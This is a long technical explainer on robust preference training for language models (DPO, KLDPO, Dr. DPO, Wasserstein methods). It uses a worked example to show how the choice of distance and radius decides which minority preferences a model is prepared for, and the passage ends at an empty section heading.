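# Who decides which changes in preferences count as small in robust alignment training

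## How robust preference training works

The language model behind a chatbot first learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents, and later training shapes how it answers people. In preference training, one of those later stages, people compare pairs of answers and the developer adjusts the model until it gives the preferred kind more often. The people who compare the answers are rarely the people who use the model, and the two groups may want different things.

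Robust preference training tries to prepare a model for preferences that differ from the ones collected. It looks for the worst case among many possible populations whose preferences are near the collected ones, and improves the model on that case. A mathematical distance defines "near", and whoever chooses that distance also decides which changes in what people want count as small enough to prepare for.

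### Preference records and rewards

Robust preference training uses preference records. Each record contains a prompt, two answers, and a label marking which answer somebody preferred. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, give the example of a student who asks how to reply to a professor's email about a late assignment. One answer suggests a polite apology and a new deadline. The other tells the student to say they were busy, and that professors have to deal with it. The label marks the polite answer as better.

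A preference label carries very little information. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes early projects in which annotators compared pairs of answers on an eight-point scale, but training reduced each rating to a win or a loss. The winner may not even be a good answer, since it only has to beat the one alternative shown.

To learn from such records, a developer needs some account of how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes a reward function r, which gives every answer to every prompt a score meant to stand for how much people prefer it. The chance that somebody prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂, given the prompt x, then depends only on the gap between the two scores:

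P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), with σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change these probabilities.

Zeng and colleagues explain where the logistic formula comes from. Suppose a person perceives each answer's reward plus some random error, and picks the answer with the larger total. If the errors are independent and follow a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, this produces the logistic formula. So when one reward function serves everybody, the model treats disagreement between people as random error around a shared score. This is a strong assumption, and Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, list it among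 the main weaknesses of standard methods, which in their view tend to skew towards the majority preference in the training data.

### From records to a loss

The older way of using preference records takes two steps. The developer fits a reward function to the records, then uses reinforcement learning to push the language model towards high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from a reference model (usually the model as it stood before this stage). Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to do without the separate reward function. Their method, DPO for short, rests on a bit of algebra. For any reward function, the best model under that penalty has a known form: take the reference model's probability for each answer, multiply it by e^(r/β), and rescale so that the probabilities add up to one. Turning this round gives the reward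 in terms of the model:

r(x, y) = β log [ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ] + a term that depends only on the prompt

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x, π₀ is the same for the reference model, and β sets how strongly the penalty holds the two together. The last term is a sum over all possible answers, which makes it very expensive to estimate. But Bradley–Terry uses only differences between rewards for the same prompt, so the term cancels. What remains is a loss for each record, with y⁺ for the preferred answer and y⁻ for the rejected one:

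loss = −log σ( β log [ π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x) ] − β log [ π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x) ] )

The loss compares how much training has raised the probability of the preferred answer, relative to the reference model, with how much it has raised that of the rejected answer. If both probabilities have changed by the same factor, the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. It falls towards zero as the preferred answer pulls ahead. If the rejected answer pulls ahead instead, the loss grows without limit. Rafailov and colleagues point out that each training step gives more weight to records that the model still orders wrongly.

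Ordinary DPO minimises the average of this loss over all records, so a view that appears in 1% of the records gets 1% of the weight. According to Lambert, DPO performed slightly worse than reinforcement learning in several comparisons, but developers of leading models still use DPO and related methods extensively because they are simple to run.

### An example with four answers

Suppose a developer asks 1,000 people how an assistant should answer someone who is thinking of moving far away from ageing parents. 890 prefer advice centred on the person's own wishes (A), 100 prefer a neutral survey of both sides (B), and 10 prefer an answer that puts duty to parents first (C). Other people would prefer a referral to a religious adviser (D), but the developer happened to ask none of them. Each favourite answer can stand for one kind of preference record, in which that answer beat another. The last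 column gives an invented loss for each kind of record after ordinary training.

| Preferred answer | People | Share | Loss on such records |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: the person's own wishes | 890 | 89% | 0.1 |
| B: neutral survey of both sides | 100 | 10% | 1 |
| C: duty to parents first | 10 | 1% | 3 |
| D: referral to a religious adviser | 0 | 0% | 5 |

The average loss is 0.22, which looks fine. Under the many-answer version of Bradley–Terry, where shares are proportional to e^r, a single reward function must score A about 4.5 points above C to reproduce these shares. Under this model, the choices of the ten people who picked C count as random error.

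The average loss changes when the model is used with a different population. If 11% of users want C, with the extra ten percentage points taken from A, the average loss rises to 0.51. If 10% want D, again taken from A, it rises to 0.71. Ordinary training gives no warning of the D case because the loss on D has zero weight in the training average. That loss could be 5 or 50, and the developer would see the same 0.22.

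### Why users differ from the people in the data

Xu and colleagues attribute such shifts to geographical region, demographics, language patterns and social trends. Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, add how people become annotators, which is hard to inspect. Lambert reports that professional workforces produce the data for the most popular models, and lists as an open question whether these workers follow the preferences they are told to apply or their own values. In many of the popular public datasets for DPO, a strong language model now picks the preferred answer, and no human judges the individual answers.

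Even the more careful preference datasets have gaps. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) draws on PRISM, which surveyed 1,500 people in 75 countries. They were a more diverse group than most alignment studies use, but all of them were English-speaking crowdworkers.

The largest recent measurement of the differences comes from Meta, in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025). The researchers surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 everyday prompts from a pool of 60 and chose among four answers to each. The researchers had prepared three of the answers, two at opposite ends of a value dimension and one in the middle. The fourth was a language model's default answer. The value dimensions came from a long-running worldwide survey of values,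 and ran from traditional to secular and from security to self-expression. People spread widely along both dimensions in all five countries, so preferences can shift when the mix of people changes within a single country.

Zhang and colleagues then put the same prompts to 21 leading models of the time. The models' English answers clustered at the secular, self-expressive end, in a region that contained only 41% of the human preference scores. (That figure is approximate, because another language model did the scoring, and its labels matched the researchers' own 80 to 91% of the time.) This matters for training because language models usually write the candidate answers that annotators compare. Averaged across models, a set of four sampled answers included a traditional one only 15% of the time, so people who want such an answer often cannot choose it. In the paper's example, which is close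 to answer D, one group of users wants a reply to grief that affirms their faith and another wants a secular reply. If the model hardly ever writes the first kind, no record can show that anybody prefers it.

Populations do not disagree about everything. In *Exploring Human Perceptions of AI Responses* (2025), participants chose answers with a risk-reducing step over answers without one 66.8% of the time. Native speakers of South Asian languages were 50% less likely than native English speakers to choose the safer answer, but neither language nor location had a statistically significant overall effect. This is evidence against assuming a large gap wherever two groups differ demographically, but weaker evidence that the groups agree, because some of the differences between language groups were large.

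### Training for the worst case

The mathematics for this kind of problem, called distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), is much older than language models. Rahimian and Mehrotra (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace it to Herbert Scarf's work on a newsvendor who must order stock knowing only the mean and variance of demand. Scarf chose the order with the highest worst-case expected profit across all probability distributions of demand with that mean and variance.

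For preference training, the starting point is the nominal distribution P₀, the distribution of preference records that the training data represent. Xu and colleagues write it out as a product: a prompt arrives from some source, an existing model writes two answers, and the Bradley–Terry model supplies the label. So P₀ already reflects who wrote the prompts and which model wrote the answers, as well as who did the labelling. Around P₀ the developer draws a robustness set (papers also call it an ambiguity set or uncertainty set), which holds every distribution P whose distance D from P₀ is at most a number ρ, the radius. Training then solves

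minimise over θ: the maximum, over all P with D(P, P₀) ≤ ρ, of the expected loss when records come from P

where θ stands for the model's parameters. It helps to read this from the inside out. For a given model, the inner maximisation finds the distribution in the set on which the model does worst. Researchers call this step the adversary, though it is a calculation and no person plays the part. The outer minimisation then looks for the parameters that make this worst result as good as possible. With a radius of zero the set contains only P₀, and the procedure is ordinary DPO. If the set contains every distribution over the kinds of record in the data, the adversary puts all its weight on the worst kind. In the example that is C, with a loss of 3.

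If the users' actual distribution lies in the robustness set, their average loss cannot exceed the maximum over the set, which training has reduced. This guarantee applies only to the average, so even if a population in which 11% want C is in the set, the people who want C may still get answers they dislike.

### The choices inside the formula

The formula leaves several choices open, including what may change. Xu and colleagues let the whole record vary. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) treats prompts and answers as reliable and varies only the labels. It argues that more data will reduce uncertainty about prompts and answers but is unlikely to settle what people prefer. Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, vary the shares of groups, the prompts and the labels, but hold the candidate answers fixed because the dataset fixes them. Given what Zhang and colleagues found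 about candidate answers, holding them fixed can do real harm, because it excludes an answer like D if no model proposed it.

Some choices of the distance D compare how probable each record is under the two distributions, and others add up the changes needed to turn one set of records into the other. The radius ρ is the largest distance allowed within the set, and a larger radius makes training more cautious.

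The worst-case rule is also a choice, although papers on preference training seldom present it as one. Rahimian and Mehrotra review other criteria, including regret, which compares a decision with the best one available had the true distribution been known. If some population's preferences are so inconsistent that no model could serve it well, the worst-case rule may focus training on that population, while minimizing regret would not, because no model could do much better for it.

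None of these choices follows from the data. Jian and Yang state the usual premise that the true distribution is unknown but "assumed to lie in" the set. If that assumption fails, the guarantee does not hold, however much the users care. The formula contains probabilities, losses and a distance, but no term for what a preference means to the person who holds it, so it treats a religious obligation towards one's parents the same way as a mild taste for short paragraphs. A model may still serve people outside the set well because of something else in its training, but the robust objective gives them no reason to expect it.

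In the example, raising the share of people who want C from 1% to 11% involves one person in ten, as does raising the share who want D from 0% to 10%. Whether either change counts as small depends on which distance is used to measure it, and the common distances give different results.

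## Sets that reweight the data: f-divergences and the people who were never asked

An f-divergence compares two distributions one kind of record at a time. It takes the ratio between a record's new share and its share in the data, and a function f turns this ratio into a penalty. Jin, Laeven and den Hertog (2025), in *Robust Optimization of Rank-Dependent Models with Uncertain Probabilities*, define it as a sum over all kinds of record i:

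D(P, P₀) = Σ p₀(i) · f( p(i) / p₀(i) )

where p₀(i) is the share of record i in the nominal distribution and p(i) is its share in P. The function f is convex and f(1) = 0, so a record whose share stays the same adds nothing.

Each choice of f gives a different divergence, and three of them are used in robust preference training. KLDPO, one of Xu and colleagues' methods, uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) uses the chi-squared divergence, and *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) uses total variation. Total variation is the easiest to picture because it equals the fraction of records that would have to change to turn one dataset into the other.

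In the example with four answers, moving ten percentage points of people from A to C gives a total variation of 0.1, a KL divergence of 0.17 and a chi-squared divergence of 1.01. Moving the same ten points from A to B also gives a total variation of 0.1, but KL falls to 0.04 and chi-squared to 0.11. KL and chi-squared are smaller for the second move because they depend heavily on ratios, and B only doubles while C grows elevenfold.

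The table turns this round. It gives the largest share that each group can reach at a radius of 0.1 when the other groups shrink in proportion. (Because f is convex, this is the cheapest way to make room, so no distribution in the set gives the group a larger share.)

| Divergence | f(t) | B, 10% of the data | C, 1% of the data | D, absent from the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL | t log t | 26% | 8% | 0% |
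| Chi-squared | (t − 1)² | 19.5% | 4.1% | 0% |
| Total variation | ½ · abs(t − 1) | 20% | 11% | 10% |

A radius of 0.1 therefore means something different under each divergence. Its meaning can even vary under one name. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* defines chi-squared with an extra factor of ½, which would let C reach 5.4% instead of 4.1%. Adjusting the radius doesn't make the sets equivalent either. To let C reach 11%, a developer needs a radius of 0.17 under KL, 1.01 under chi-squared and 0.1 under total variation, but at those radii B can reach 31%, 40% and 20% respectively. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes the general point that the set defines the shift being protected against, and the radius is only part of the set.

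### Answers outside the data

The two zeros for D follow from how fast f grows. If D has a tiny nominal share p₀ and a share p among the users, its term in the sum is p₀ · f(p/p₀), which equals p · f(t)/t, where t = p/p₀. As p₀ shrinks towards zero, t grows without limit. For KL, f(t)/t is log t, which also grows without limit. For chi-squared, it is (t − 1)²/t, which is roughly t and grows much faster. For total variation, it approaches ½. When p₀ is exactly zero, the definition uses the limit of this term as p₀ approaches zero.

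So under KL or chi-squared, a population in which even one user in a million wants D is infinitely far from the data, and no radius brings it into the set. Economists have met the same difficulty. In *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning with Wasserstein Distance*, Kido (2022) considers a state government that must decide who should enter an employment programme using only data from a trial in another state. Earlier robust methods assumed that anything that could happen in the government's own state could also happen in the trial state. Kido drops this assumption for people's responses to the programme, since economic circumstances may differ between the states.

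If just one of the 1,000 people had asked for a religious adviser, the set with radius 0.1 would allow D to reach 3.7% under KL and 1.1% under chi-squared.

In theory, D lies inside the support of P₀, because Xu and colleagues define P₀ with a language model that writes the answers, and such a model gives every possible text some probability, however small. If such records had a nominal probability of one in a billion, a KL set with radius 0.1 could still raise it to about 0.7%. But training has only a sample to use in place of P₀, so anything missing from the sample again has probability zero.

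Total variation does admit D. When D rises from 0% to 10%, it adds 0.05 to the sum, and the shrinking groups add another 0.05. But the set also admits every other unseen record at up to 10%, including one in which somebody prefers a string of random letters to a helpful reply. Gao and Kleywegt (2016), in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*, criticise another f-divergence, Burg entropy, for the same reason, because the radius limits how much probability can move but not how extreme the outcomes that receive it can be. *Generalized Resilience and Robust Statistics* (2019) points out that if the loss has no upper limit, the worst case over a total variation set is infinite whatever the model does. The DPO loss has no upper limit, so a set that allowed every conceivable record would direct training at absurd ones.

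Existing algorithms avoid this by only reweighting the dataset, so they again leave out D. An algorithm needs the text of the prompt and both answers to compute a loss. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* fits a robust reward function to a fixed dataset of preference records, and no weighting of that dataset can add a person who wants a religious adviser. In the example, the adversary would move its ten percentage points to C.

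Adding the single worst record to the dataset would not help much. *Data-Driven Two-Stage Conic Optimization with Zero-One Uncertainties* (Subramanyam, El Tonbari and Kim, 2021) studies networks, such as power grids, whose parts seldom fail. Under total variation, the worst case can put weight only on the failures in the historical data and on the worst possible one, a complete breakdown, so it leaves out every unrecorded partial failure. In the paper's small example, the resulting plans were no better at any radius than plans that ignored robustness.

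### How KLDPO sets the weights

KLDPO applies a KL set to the DPO loss. A search through every distribution in the set looks hopeless, but the problem has an equivalent form, its dual, with only one unknown number τ:

worst-case loss = the minimum over τ > 0 of: τρ + τ log( average over P₀ of e^(loss/τ) )

At the best τ, the worst-case distribution gives each record i a probability proportional to

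p₀(i) · e^(loss(i)/τ)

The weight on a record rises exponentially with its loss. Xu and colleagues call τ a temperature, and lowering it concentrates more weight on the records with the highest loss. With a radius of 0.1, the best τ in the example is about 1.4. The worst-case distribution then has 77% A, 16% B and 7% C, and its average loss is 0.45, compared with 0.22 for the data. A record that prefers C counts almost seven times as much as it does in ordinary DPO.

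The practical algorithm treats the temperature τ as a setting instead of solving for it, so the developer no longer chooses the radius directly. A fixed τ corresponds to a large radius while the losses are far apart and a smaller one as they move closer together. Xu and colleagues set τ between 0.005 and 0.1 for the language models they tested on public benchmarks. With the invented losses in the example, even 0.1 would put almost all the weight on C, which corresponds to a KL radius of 4.6. Real losses may well be closer together, but at a τ of 0.005, a record whose loss is only 0.01 higher than another's still counts about seven times as much.

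Training in batches adds another approximation. The published algorithm weights all records in the dataset against one another at each step. For a large model, that would mean computing every record's loss before every update, so the obvious shortcut is to weight each record only against the others in a small batch. With 64 records in a batch, more than half of the batches in the example contain no C record, and in those the reweighting can favour only B.

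KLDPO may also need more data than ordinary DPO. For a simplified class of models, Xu and colleagues prove that the error in the model's parameters shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/4) under KLDPO and n^(−1/2) under DPO, where n is the number of records. If these rates are exact, halving the error takes 16 times as many records under KLDPO and 4 times as many under DPO. They leave open whether a better analysis would close the gap. Their bound for KLDPO also contains a constant that can grow exponentially with the largest possible loss, and they describe this exponential growth as typical of KL sets.

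### A minority or a mistake

A record has a high loss when the model predicts the opposite label. This happens when the annotator belongs to a minority, but also when they misread the question or clicked on the wrong answer. KLDPO's weights depend only on the loss, so it treats both cases alike. If the ten people who chose C were careless, KLDPO gives their mistakes seven times the weight that ordinary DPO does.

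Researchers knew of this problem before anyone applied DRO to language models. *DORO* (2021) identifies sensitivity to outliers as a direct cause of DRO's unstable results. Its remedy is to filter out the worst-fitting records at each update, according to *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024). In the example, a developer who set the filter at 1% would remove exactly the ten people who want C. *Contextures* (2025) reports a related experiment on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants, with four groups by race and sex. Removing 1,000 high-loss records greatly improved DRO's performance. *Contextures* acknowledges that not all of them were outliers, which is reason for some suspicion of a fairness method that works better without the hardest cases.

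Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) address labelling errors in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*. Their method, Dr. DPO, also uses a KL set around the data, but it reverses the weighting, so records with higher loss get less weight. The paper describes the method as optimising against the worst case, but the formula maximises the log-likelihood over the set and so selects the most favourable distribution. Each record's weight is proportional to e^(−loss/β′), where β′ acts as a temperature.

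The form of the DPO loss makes the two methods easy to compare. The loss on a record is −log q, where q is the probability that the model gives to the recorded label. At a temperature of 1, KLDPO's weights are proportional to 1/q and Dr. DPO's weights are proportional to q. In the example they give:

| Preferred answer | Share in the data | Weight in KLDPO, τ = 1 | Weight in Dr. DPO, β′ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
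| A | 89% | 67.5% | 95.6% |
| B | 10% | 18.7% | 4.4% |
| C | 1% | 13.8% | 0.06% |

From the same records and the same losses, C gets more than 200 times as much weight under KLDPO as under Dr. DPO.

Wu and colleagues illustrate their method with two records, one with a loss of 0.1 and one with a loss of 1.0. The second has a swapped label, and with β′ at 0.1 Dr. DPO gives it practically no weight. In the example with four answers, records from people who prefer a neutral survey also have a loss of 1, even though their labels were not swapped.

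To test the method, Wu and colleagues swapped up to 40% of the labels in a public dataset of about 170,000 dialogues. At 40%, the model trained with Dr. DPO ordered 58.8% of the test pairs correctly, compared with 55.2% for ordinary DPO. That is decent evidence that Dr. DPO resists random errors. It also did better when they swapped no labels, by 66.2% to 63.6%, from which they infer that the original dataset contains errors. That may be true, but the test pairs come from the same dataset, so a method that fit the majority view more closely by ignoring minorities could also score higher.

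Some methods do more than lower a record's weight. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) assumes that a single general model of human intention lies behind all labels, and that departures from it have outside causes such as distraction or tampering. Its method estimates the probability that each record's label was flipped, using the length of the answers, how predictable the text is and how confidently the model ranks the pair. If the estimate exceeds one half, training teaches the model to prefer the answer that the annotator rejected. This is the right correction for a slip, but it would train the model against the preferences of a sincere minority, which is worse than giving them less weight. The assumption of a single intention rules out such minorities from the start.

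Jian and Yang classify KLDPO as a method for handling shifts in preferences and Dr. DPO as a method for handling noise. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* treats shifts as one form of noise and guards against both. Jian and Yang's classification seems more useful, but it requires a developer to know which problem a dataset has, and they can't tell from a single label per record. Asking the same people again would help, because someone who puts duty to parents first will probably do so again next week, while someone who misclicked is unlikely to repeat the mistake.

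### When the majority's answer still ranks first

Even if the high losses do come from a minority, reweighting may not change which model is chosen. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, proved this for classification, where each error has a loss of 1 and each correct answer a loss of 0. The adversary raises the total weight of the errors as far as the radius allows. In the first table, under KL with a radius of 0.1, a model with 1% errors has a worst case of 8%, and a model with 10% errors has a worst case of 26%. Fewer errors on the data always mean a better worst case, at least until the worst case reaches 100%, so choosing a model by its worst case is the same as choosing it by its ordinary error rate.

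Real training uses smoother losses, but Hu and colleagues extend the result to a family that includes the logistic loss, which DPO uses. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, robust training can make the same decisions as ordinary training. For example, if 90% of people prefer the first of two answers to a prompt, ordinary training learns a 90% probability that the first is preferred, which corresponds to a reward gap of 2.2. A KL set with radius 0.1 lets the minority's share grow to 26%, so the robust model learns a probability of 74% and a gap of about 1.1. It is less confident but still ranks the majority's answer first. If the radius were large enough to include an even split, the model would be indifferent, but no radius would make it prefer the minority's answer.

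The smaller gap still matters because it makes a chatbot give the minority's answer more often. Someone who checks only which answer ranks first would miss this.

Hu and colleagues trace their result to the adversary's freedom to weight each record separately. They propose that the user sort the records into groups and let the adversary change only the groups' shares. On census records grouped by the outcome to predict, the worst-case error was 30.4% after both ordinary and f-divergence training. Training with the groups lowered it to 19.1% but raised the ordinary error from 15.3% to 18.7%. The improvement depends on somebody naming the right groups in advance.

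According to *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (2022), methods that reweight training records, including most forms of DRO, cannot by themselves make a model robust to new distributions. The paper mainly concerns models with far more parameters than training records. Such a model can fit every record almost perfectly, and then changing the weights has little effect. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) had already found that group-based DRO could be much more robust than ordinary training if strong regularisation kept the model from fitting every record. Giving small groups more weight was less reliable, because it almost matched DRO on one image dataset but did worse than ordinary training on a language dataset.

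This difficulty is probably milder in preference training, where runs are short. In their benchmark tests, Xu and colleagues trained KLDPO for two passes over the data, and the DPO penalty also keeps the model near its starting point. So the weights can still matter, although their effect might fade with much longer training.

### No measure of similarity

An f-divergence does not depend on what the records contain. Gao and Kleywegt illustrate this with a low-contrast photograph taken by a poor camera. They compare its distribution of grey levels with those of the true image and of a version too dark to show much detail. The KL divergence is 5.05 for the true image and 2.33 for the dark one, so any KL set around the low-contrast image that is large enough to include the true image also includes the dark one. KL compares the share of pixels at each grey level separately, without accounting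 for how similar neighbouring greys look.

This puts a request for a religious adviser exactly as far from the preference data as a preference for random letters. Yet people who want the adviser may have much in common with the ten who put duty to parents first, and a developer could learn something about D from the records on C. To use that information, the developer needs a distance based on how similar two records are.

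## Sets that move the data: the ground cost in Wasserstein robustness

The Wasserstein distance compares two distributions by the work it takes to turn one into the other. Zhu and colleagues liken this to reshaping one pile of sand into another, where the work depends on how much sand has to move and how far. For the low-contrast photograph on which KL went wrong, Gao and Kleywegt calculate a Wasserstein distance of 30.7 to the true image and 84.0 to the overly dark one. A set around the photograph can therefore include the true image and leave out the dark one.

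The ground cost is the distance assigned between two data points. For grey levels, which run from 0 to 255, the difference between two levels is a natural measure of how different they look. Preference records have no such scale, so somebody has to decide how far a record in which the person's own wishes win (A) is from one in which duty to parents wins (C).

### Transport plans

A transport plan γ lists, for every two kinds of record i and j, the share of all records γ(i, j) that changes from i to j. The ground cost c(i, j) is the price of that change per unit of probability, and a record that stays as it is costs nothing. The Wasserstein distance is the total cost of the cheapest plan:

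W(P, P₀) = minimum over all plans γ of Σ c(i, j) · γ(i, j)

The amounts leaving each i must add up to its share in the data, p₀(i), and the amounts arriving at each j must add up to its share in the other population, p(j).

In the example with four answers, suppose that only A records may change, and that the developer sets the cost of turning A into C at 0.5, A into B at 2 and A into D at 1. With a radius of 0.1, 20 percentage points can move from A to C, because 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. Alternatively, 5 points can move to B or 10 to D. The table gives the share each group can reach if the whole radius is used on it.

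| Cost of changing A into C, B and D | C, 1% of the data | B, 10% of the data | D, absent from the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 2 and 1 | 21% | 15% | 10% |
| 2, 0.5 and 1 | 6% | 30% | 10% |
| 0.5, 2 and infinite | 21% | 15% | 0% |

Every row uses the same data and radius. Swapping two ground costs swaps what is protected, and D can now enter the set even though nobody in the data asked for it.

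A low cost means that a change counts as small, so populations that have undergone it fall inside the set and training prepares for them. It is easy to get this backwards. A developer who considers duty to parents very important might give the change from A to C a high cost, which would reduce the protection of the people who hold that view.

A ground cost can also stand for different things. In the photograph example, Gao and Kleywegt mention both how similar two grey levels look and how likely a device is to record one when the true level is the other. For preferences, these readings can conflict. An answer about duty to parents differs a lot in content from one about the person's own wishes, which is a reason for a high cost. But if the developer plans to release the model in a country where many people put their parents first, a change in preference between the two answers is likely,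 which is a reason for a low cost. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* warns that in robust DPO "the transport cost may not reflect human similarity". Even a perfect measure of similarity would not settle whether the set should be based on similarity.

A full ground cost would also assign values to changes to the B and C records. The developer can't choose all these values freely if the cost is to be a metric, or true distance, because the direct route between two records can't be longer than a detour through a third. With C at 0.5 from A and B at 2, the distance between B and C must lie between 1.5 and 2.5. If the developer judges C and D to be only 0.2 apart, then D is at most 0.7 from A, and it can reach at least 14% instead of 10%. A judgement about C thus affects the treatment of D, which no f-divergence allows.

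A metric is also symmetric, though Gao and Kleywegt note that many of the results hold without symmetry. With an asymmetric ground cost, the spread of a minority view could count as a small change and its disappearance as a large one.

### Finding the worst case record by record

With a Wasserstein set, the adversary chooses a transport plan γ that maximises Σ γ(i, j) · loss(j) while keeping the total transport cost at or below the radius ρ. All records share this limit, but duality breaks the problem into a separate one for each record.

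To do this, replace the limit on the total cost with a price λ. The adversary may now spend what it likes, but it pays λ for each unit of cost and gets λ back for each unit of the budget that it leaves unspent. Its objective becomes

λρ + Σ γ(i, j) · [ loss(j) − λ c(i, j) ]

For a plan within the budget, this is at least as large as the original objective, because the refund is never negative. So the maximum of the new objective is an upper bound on the worst case. Nothing links the records any more, and the adversary can send each one to whichever j makes the bracket largest. The bound is therefore

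λρ + Σ p₀(i) · max over j of [ loss(j) − λ c(i, j) ]

Every penalty rate for moving the data gives an upper bound on the worst-case expected loss. Gao and Kleywegt prove that the lowest of these bounds equals the worst case for any nominal distribution, under very general conditions on the loss.

With the first row of costs in the table, the adversary changes no records when the multiplier on the ground cost is 7, because turning an A record into a C record raises its loss by 2.9 but incurs a penalty of 7 × 0.5 = 3.5. The bound is then 0.7 plus the ordinary average loss of 0.22, or 0.92. When the multiplier is 5, the gain exceeds the penalty for every A record, and the bound is 1.08. The lowest bound is 0.80, at a multiplier of 5.8, where the gain equals the penalty. The adversary then turns 200 of the 890 A records into C records, the most the radius allows. The worst-case population has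 69% A, 10% B and 21% C.

The adversary moves nothing to D, even though D has a higher loss than C, because a change from A to D gains 4.9 per unit of cost, while a change from A to C gains 5.8. With the second row of costs, D gives the largest gain per unit of cost, so the adversary moves ten points there and the worst case is 0.71.

In KLDPO, a record's weight depends on its own loss. In Wasserstein robustness, a record matters if a change with a low ground cost would give it a high loss, even when the model handles the original record well. Gao and Kleywegt also show that whenever a worst case exists for a dataset, there is one in which the adversary in effect rewrites the dataset, moving each record as a whole to a single place or leaving it where it is, except that at most one record is split in two.

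The ground cost can also deter the adversary from using absurd records. Suppose that the loss on a preference for random letters is 50 and that turning an A record into such a preference has a cost of 100. The gain is only about 0.5 per unit of cost, so the adversary prefers C. This fails if loss grows faster than cost as records get stranger, because the worst case is then infinite however much the cost is scaled up. Xu and colleagues avoid this problem in their theory by assuming a bounded loss and a bounded space of records.

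An infinite cost rules out a change entirely, because any plan that makes that change to even a tiny share of records has an infinite total cost and falls outside every radius. In the third row of the table, even a loss of 5,000 on D would not change the worst case. The KL divergence also gives D a share of zero, but it does so because nobody in the data chose D, whereas here the developer's choice of cost excludes it. Any method that holds part of the record fixed implicitly puts an infinite cost on changing that part, even if the developer never writes one down.

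### Many small changes or a few large ones

So far the distance has been of order 1, so the plan's cost is the average distance that records move. A Wasserstein distance of order p raises each distance to the power p, averages the results, and takes the p-th root of that average. Li and Mao (2022) explain in *A General Wasserstein Framework for Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization* that, at the same radius, a higher order gives a smaller set whose distributions stay closer to the data. At infinite order, no record may move further than the radius.

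The next table keeps the first row of costs, treats them as distances, and again uses a radius of 0.1.

| Order | C can reach | B can reach | D can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 15% | 10% |
| 2 | 5% | 10.25% | 1% |
| Infinite | 1% | 10% | 0% |

At order 2, the average squared distance can be at most 0.01. The change from A to C has a squared distance of 0.25, so up to 4% of the population can make it. At infinite order, nothing in the example can change, because the nearest alternative to A is 0.5 away.

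According to Li and Mao, order 1 can let in distributions that are too spread out to be plausible, while orders of 2 and above exclude distributions with infinite variance, which matter in finance because rare, extreme losses occur. They propose summarising the costs of the moves in other ways, such as averaging over the highest-cost fraction of moves, which gives sets between order 1 and infinite order.

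The order of the Wasserstein distance determines how heavily a large change in a few people's preferences counts relative to a small change in everyone's. If everyone's preferences shift by 0.1, the distance is 0.1 at every order, so raising the order never removes the population from the set. But the distance grows with the order when only a few people want something entirely different, and the population can then fall outside the set. A small religious community in a mostly secular country is therefore among the first groups to lose protection as the order rises.

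### WDPO and the gradient penalty

Xu and colleagues apply Wasserstein sets to preference training in a method called WDPO. In their theory, they assume a metric d between whole records but don't specify which one. Their bound on the error in the model's parameters shrinks at the same n^(−1/4) rate as the KLDPO bound, but without the exponential constant that appears in the KLDPO bound.

*Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* has since improved the rate for both methods to n^(−1/2), up to logarithmic factors, for the same simplified class of models. This answers the question Xu and colleagues left open and suggests that robust training need not require much more data than ordinary DPO. Neither result helps anyone choose d. As long as the answers are varied enough in every distribution in the set, the theorem for WDPO holds even for a metric that places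 religious advice close to random letters.

The exact dual is impractical to compute for text because the adversary would have to search through every possible altered version of each record. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (the words and pieces of words a language model reads), there are 10^500 possible answers of 100 tokens. WDPO therefore uses an approximation for small changes.

Suppose that a record is a point in a space where small steps make sense, and that the adversary moves it by a step δ. The loss rises by about g · δ, where g is the gradient, a vector that points in the direction of steepest increase. At order 2, the step costs λ‖δ‖². The most profitable step is δ = g / 2λ, and it gains ‖g‖² / 4λ. Putting this into the dual, where ρ² takes the place of ρ at order 2, and choosing the best λ gives

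worst case ≈ average loss + ρ · √( average of ‖g‖² )

Training now minimises the ordinary DPO loss plus a penalty for steep changes in the loss around the records, and no longer searches over altered records. Xu and colleagues take this formula from an earlier theorem, which covers radii that shrink in proportion to 1/√n as the dataset size n grows.

Much of the protection in the example also disappears. The exact adversary can move records from A to C or D because it compares the losses at both ends, but the penalty depends only on the slope of the loss at A. If the loss is flat around the A records, they add nothing to the penalty, however high the loss is on C or D.

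### The cost that the embedding layer supplies

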